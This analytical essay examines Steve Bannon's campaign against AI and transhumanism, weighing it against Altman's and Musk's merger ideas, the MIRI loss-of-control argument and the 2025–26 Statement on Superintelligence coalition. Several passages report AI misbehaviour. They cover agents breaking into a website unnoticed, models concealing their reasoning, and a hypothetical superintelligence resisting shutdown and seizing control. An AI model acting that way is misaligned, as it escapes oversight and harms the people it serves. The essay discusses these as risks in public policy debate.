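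In Bannon's version the victim is all of humanity rather than white people, so it makes no claim about race. But he keeps the rest of the story, in which a hidden elite is deliberately getting rid of a people. Just before the remark he complained that critics were "all over Tucker", meaning the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had promoted the theory on Fox News. Bannon did not say the original theory was false, so a listener who believes it can keep believing it and accept his version too. His campaign against visas for skilled foreign workers makes that easier, because in it he argues that outsiders are taking Americans' places.

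The borrowed story is also wrong about AI. Some of the people Bannon accuses have discussed merging with machines in public for years, yet he told the audience it had not heard of the project because "they don't want to talk about it". He would be more convincing if he quoted their public statements.

In the Salient interview, Bannon also called "transgenderism" a "predicate to transhumanism", meaning something that prepares the way for it. He gave no reasons, but he may think that both treat the body as something a person can change at will. Martine Rothblatt, a transgender entrepreneur and prominent transhumanist, agrees that the two are related and published *From Transgender to Transhuman* in 2011. But most transgender patients want the body of an ordinary man or woman, which is very different from wanting to live forever or think faster than any human. Bannon made the remark while explaining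 how the issue had helped Trump win votes, and it mainly serves to link an unfamiliar subject to one his audience already cares about.

### What Altman and Musk have said

The strongest evidence for Bannon's charge that AI leaders want to supersede humanity is *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman writes that humans "will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", and he sees two possible outcomes. Humanity can be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that is needed only to start a computer) and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or it can work out how to merge with its machines.

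Altman prefers the merger because he thinks two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He argues that it is better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The merger might involve electrodes in the brain, or just close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun because people follow prompts from their phones, and Joe Allen describes the first stage the same way in *Dark Aeon*. Altman admits that he had become badly addicted to the internet.

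The essay shows that Altman expected unaltered humans to lose their place and thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", but it does not show that he wants humanity to disappear. He called for worldwide coordination to manage the change and did not suggest that people might refuse it. This supports Bannon's complaint about consent better than his talk of replacement. Altman has also acted on the idea by co-founding Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

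Critics on the left make the same charge as Bannon. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in The Nation, contrasts the essay with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, fears that the rich will merge and leave everyone else behind. But Torres goes too far in claiming that Altman's "best-case scenario" is for ordinary people to be enslaved and then eliminated, because the best case in the essay is a merger that prevents such a conflict. Torres's better example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. If the report is accurate, Page welcomes the outcome that Altman was trying to avoid.

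Musk gives much the same reason for Neuralink as Altman gives for the merger. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that the same could happen to people. The company's long-term aim is therefore a symbiosis of people and AI. At a presentation covered by Verdict, he predicted that even harmless AI would outstrip humans. According to Business Insider's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em*, he has used that phrase to sum up the company's mission. He too has called humanity a "biological boot loader".

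This is the parents' dilemma again, with AI in place of the other family's child. People who would rather stay as they are must accept an implant because the competition has improved. Musk presents that competition as a fact of nature, but his own AI company is helping to create it. Bannon's objection is strong here, because Musk sells both the AI and the implants and is therefore a poor judge of whether the public needs either.

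### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

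Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans.

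Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Nash (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*, quotes his reasons at length. Amodei wrote that people have always defended autocracy by saying it decides faster and better than democracy, but that even if this were true, society should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI, but not to letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing drugs, which he often favours.

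The distinction covers Amodei's remark about life-critical decisions if he meant things like driving. It is harder to apply to an economy in which AI decides who gets what, because that sounds a lot like governing. He had raised such an economy only as a possibility, however. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

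These statements, in which three of the most important AI leaders publicly rejected machine rule, count against Bannon's claim that such leaders share a plan to supersede humanity. But the leaders also had a political reason to make them. Mills reports that some executives feared that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a political backlash. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, had just used language similar to that of War Room, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

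A promise of human control also doesn't determine what the companies' products will do. Wang himself found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. And the dispute was about who makes decisions, while much of Bannon's argument is about altered bodies. Altman can defend human agency and invest in brain implants without contradicting himself, because he thinks people will keep up by merging with machines.

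### The struggle inside Trump's movement

Some critics think Bannon's real subject is power. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* describes a contest between his populists and Musk's technologists over Trump's coalition. Their worst quarrel in the winter of 2024–25 was over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Bannon called the programme a scam, and Musk promised to "go to war" for it. When Trump took a position, Inskeep reports, he supported the visas. Bannon had lost that dispute, and warnings about "Homo sapiens 2.0" let him attack Musk on an issue where religious voters were more likely to side with him.

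Bannon's claims about Musk should be checked because the two are rivals, but Musk's statements about symbiosis confirm the central point. Douthat, who has no stake in the feud, wrote in his column that Bannon's warnings "may sound paranoid" but come close to what many people in Silicon Valley confidently expect. He added that those people may be wrong, because he thinks much AI work rests on a misunderstanding of consciousness.

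Truthdig's more awkward reply is that Trump's movement is absorbing transhumanism. Musk now calls himself "probably a cultural Christian", and the essay compares Christian hopes of resurrection with transhumanist plans to revive frozen bodies. The comparison is weak evidence, since people can tell similar stories about the future and still oppose each other. Musk's praise for Christian principles also falls well short of a conversion.

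The government's conduct is better evidence. Trump met AI executives at the White House in September 2026, and the next month Musk received the National Medal of Science in Washington. Bannon told Inskeep in January 2025 that the billionaires at Trump's inauguration were there because the movement had broken them. Nearly two years later they still had access to the president, and Musk was still building the AI and the implants.

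## Where Bannon agrees with AI safety researchers and where he parts from them

Bannon also warns that people will lose control of superhuman machines. He shares this fear with many AI safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to prevent disasters. Few of them share his theology, and some are transhumanists themselves. Even so, he signed a statement with some of them in 2025 and spoke at a conference with them in 2026.

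### The loss-of-control argument

The best-known version comes from the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years or decades.
2. Engineers do not design a modern AI part by part. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system is aiming at.
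3. Training rewards success at hard tasks, and systems that pursue goals persistently tend to succeed. Training therefore tends to produce systems that pursue goals.
4. Those goals will differ from the ones the engineers had in mind, because many different goals lead to the same good performance in training.
5. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence could achieve it more reliably with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch it off.
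6. If it came into conflict with people, it would win, because it would be better at strategy, persuasion and science.
7. People would get only one attempt, since they could not correct their mistake after such a system had taken over.

For step 4, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and sex because it helped them have more children, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. The pair conclude that governments should agree to stop the work everywhere, and MIRI includes a draft treaty in the book's online resources.

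Step 7 is easy to doubt because, if AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build one that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to escape teaches little about one that can. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier found their book less coherent than their earlier writing and complained of "premises that aren't fully explained". But gradual progress helps only if people can see what the weaker systems are doing. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that this is getting harder, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

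### What Bannon repeats

Bannon repeats the parts of this argument that need no technical knowledge. He says that nobody knows how to control such a system, that its makers admit the danger, and that nobody can reverse the change.

He leaves out steps 3 and 4, which explain why a machine would act against its makers' wishes, and points instead to the character of the makers, whom he calls irresponsible. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that even careful, public-spirited engineers would fail with present methods, which is why they put "anyone" in their title. A listener who knows only Bannon's version might think that more responsible people could build the machine safely.

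Bannon also uses irreversibility more broadly than AI safety researchers do. They argue that the change brought by superintelligence would be permanent because nobody would have the power to undo it. He applies the idea to the whole path, including genetically altered children and lost jobs. But societies have reversed some changes that once looked permanent. Governments removed lead from petrol after cars had burned it for decades, and a country that allowed gene editing could later forbid it, although people already altered would remain. His claim is much stronger for superintelligence than for the rest.

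### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 with Bannon among the first signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

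1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* Bannon had recommended to his listeners in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's March 2023 call for a six-month halt on AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

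In a national poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to race under some rules. The relevant figure is the 64 percent, which is still a clear majority.

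Bannon interviewed Tegmark on War Room the day the statement came out. Both men had signed it, but they disagreed about how to stop China from building superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut off its money and technology, while Tegmark argued that China's leaders would hold back because they want to stay in control. A transcript of the broadcast labels much of Tegmark's speech as Joe Allen's, so readers can easily mistake the institute's arguments for those of Bannon's show.

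### The Washington conference

Bannon's next big appearance with the institute came during a public dispute over the dangers of AI. On the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the threats. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that his two main reasons were that AI was getting better at improving itself and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone noticing at the time. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. On Monday 14 September, Trump dismissed existential fears as "a hoax" and ruled out new federal restrictions.

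The institute held its "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington the next day. Axios had announced Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as a participant. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, told the audience that an AI smarter than people would escape human control, and he called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He said the two had quite different opinions of the president but had to rise above partisanship.

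Sanders and Bannon agreed most closely about the AI companies. Sanders said a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Earlier that month he had used Bannon's word "oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bannon accused AI executives of wanting "to socialize all the risk with the American people" while keeping the profits.

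After the July break-in, both speakers had better evidence than a year earlier, because agents had done something harmful while nobody was watching. But the break-in does not show that the first serious failure will be the last. People discovered what had happened, and a company head then cited it as a reason to slow down. According to step 7, people will not be able to learn from failure in this way with a superintelligence.

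### A superintelligence that obeys

The alliance depends partly on nobody knowing how to control a superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition that would end if researchers found a way to do so and the public approved. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

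Yudkowsky and Soares also object to losing control, not to superhuman AI itself. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of hiding this behind their book's title, because they would welcome superintelligence once people were ready for it. The essay exaggerates when it says they want to build it "as quickly as possible", since they are calling for a worldwide halt, but it is right that their objection is conditional. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which leaves room for a better one.

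Bannon thinks building superintelligence is blasphemous, so he would consider even a safe one wrong. He also fears it for a secular reason, because a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly would give enormous power to the people he calls oligarchs. Solving the control problem could therefore make the concentration of power worse. Some of his new allies share this concern. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, notes that the institute's "Pro-Human AI Declaration" calls for avoiding concentrations of power and protecting human agency. The Statement on Superintelligence has no such requirement beyond public approval.

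### Enhancing human beings

Musk and Altman hope people will keep up with AI by merging with it. MIRI's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* calls that project "doomed" because even if a person with an implant could run ten computers at once by thought, an AI could run a million, ten thousand times faster. Bannon could quote this against Neuralink, since the argument removes Musk's main reason for putting chips in healthy people.

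Bannon could not endorse the next line, that "humanity should be augmenting humans". MIRI hopes that smarter people could help find a way out of the danger, and a halt to AI development would give them time. It does not expect enhanced people to compete with a superintelligence. For Bannon, this plan would use a ban on one part of transhumanism to advance another.

The two sides can support the same ban because the statement does not cover implants or genes. They would begin to disagree if they won the ban. A small programme for volunteer scientists would put little pressure on ordinary parents, so it would not necessarily lead to the divided species Bannon predicts. But he would have good reason to ask how anyone would keep it small.

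### China

Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence has to say what China would do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on the day of the conference that the United States could not have a moratorium because "we will lose the race". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he had told CNN that hasty regulation would be a threat to every American. The risk of losing the race is a serious objection to a halt by the United States alone, but it has less force against a treaty that binds both countries.

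Sanders wants such a treaty and called on Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. Bannon told the same audience that the United States should first "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party and then regulate it domestically. He demanded "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology".

If a quarantine slowed China, American companies could slow down too without falling behind, which is the best reason to combine the quarantine with a prohibition. But a quarantine alone does nothing to restrain those companies, which Bannon says are summoning the demon. China could also develop its own chips, and it may be less willing to let in inspectors if the United States is trying to cut it off.

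Tegmark's argument is that a superintelligence nobody can control would take power from the Communist Party as surely as from Congress. Musk said in 2023 that he had made a similar point to Chinese officials. A rough calculation shows when it would be enough. Let a government value winning the race with a machine it controls at 100, a world in which nobody builds one at 0, and loss of control at −1,000. If the probability of losing control is *p*, the expected value of building first is:

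100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

This is above zero only if *p* is less than about 9 percent. A government that thought the danger greater would not want to build first, even if it cared nothing for the rest of the world. But before staying out, it would also need to know that its rival had stopped, because staying out while the rival goes ahead does not remove the danger and gives up any chance of winning.

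Tegmark's argument therefore works only if leaders on both sides take the danger seriously and can check on each other. Trump evidently thinks *p* is close to zero. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is true only if the winner can control what it has built. The self-restraint Tegmark describes also would not cover weaker systems that China can control, such as military ones, which Bannon's quarantine at least addresses.

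### The president, Congress and the states

Sanders wants Congress to act, and at the conference he promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon prefers executive action by Trump because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He was right about the delay, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. But Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before. A president can also revoke earlier executive orders, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. A later president could revoke any order Bannon obtained, so a prohibition that has to last until scientists agree would need a law.

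Bannon's preference makes more sense if the important contest is inside the White House. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal, described that contest on War Room in January 2026. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises the interview. The contest set accelerationists, led by Marc Andreessen, against populists worried about jobs, national security officials worried about China, and pro-family groups worried about chatbots and deepfake pornography. Bannon called it "by far the most vicious" fight he had seen in Washington.

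None of those three groups had loss of control as its main concern. War Room's complaints are just as varied, and Fortune (2026) lists copyright theft and job destruction among them. This breadth helps Bannon gather support, but it also lets the White House satisfy many of his allies with a law on children's chatbots while leaving superintelligence unregulated.

Bannon has also defended the right of states to regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a form of federal preemption. Bannon campaigned against the proposal, and when senators offered to shorten the period to five years, he said that was still long enough for the companies to do their damage. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Bannon opposed that too, although presidential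 orders are his preferred method.

Bannon's argument about irreversibility is strong here, because if a state has to wait five years to act, the important decisions may already have been made. But state laws have limited power over superintelligence. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and gives them a way to report critical incidents. Such rules can reveal a danger, but if California banned superintelligence, a company could build it in another state.

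### The case for going ahead

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, thought the alarm itself was mistaken. In August of that year, he wrote that "doomers" had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals behind, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. This is evidence against a sudden takeover by one company's system, but not evidence that anyone can control such systems, since several competing companies could all fail to do so. Sacks's observation has also become less convincing, because a year later Amodei named AI's growing ability to improve itself as a reason to slow down.

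Other accelerationists argue that if superintelligence would cure a disease ten years sooner, a ten-year prohibition would lead to deaths that could have been prevented. The statement's organisers answer that controllable tools built for particular problems can deliver the medical benefits. They may be right, but nobody knows whether such tools would produce cures as quickly.

Another objection is that warnings of doom are advertising. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, argued in 2025 that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. Warning that a machine could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors. This objection weakens Bannon's argument because he cites AI executives' own warnings as evidence. He distrusts these executives on almost everything else, and he told the conference that they were trying to profit from the crisis.

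But a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Acemoglu himself signed the statement and attended the September conference. Bannon would do better to rely on people with less financial interest in the warning, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.
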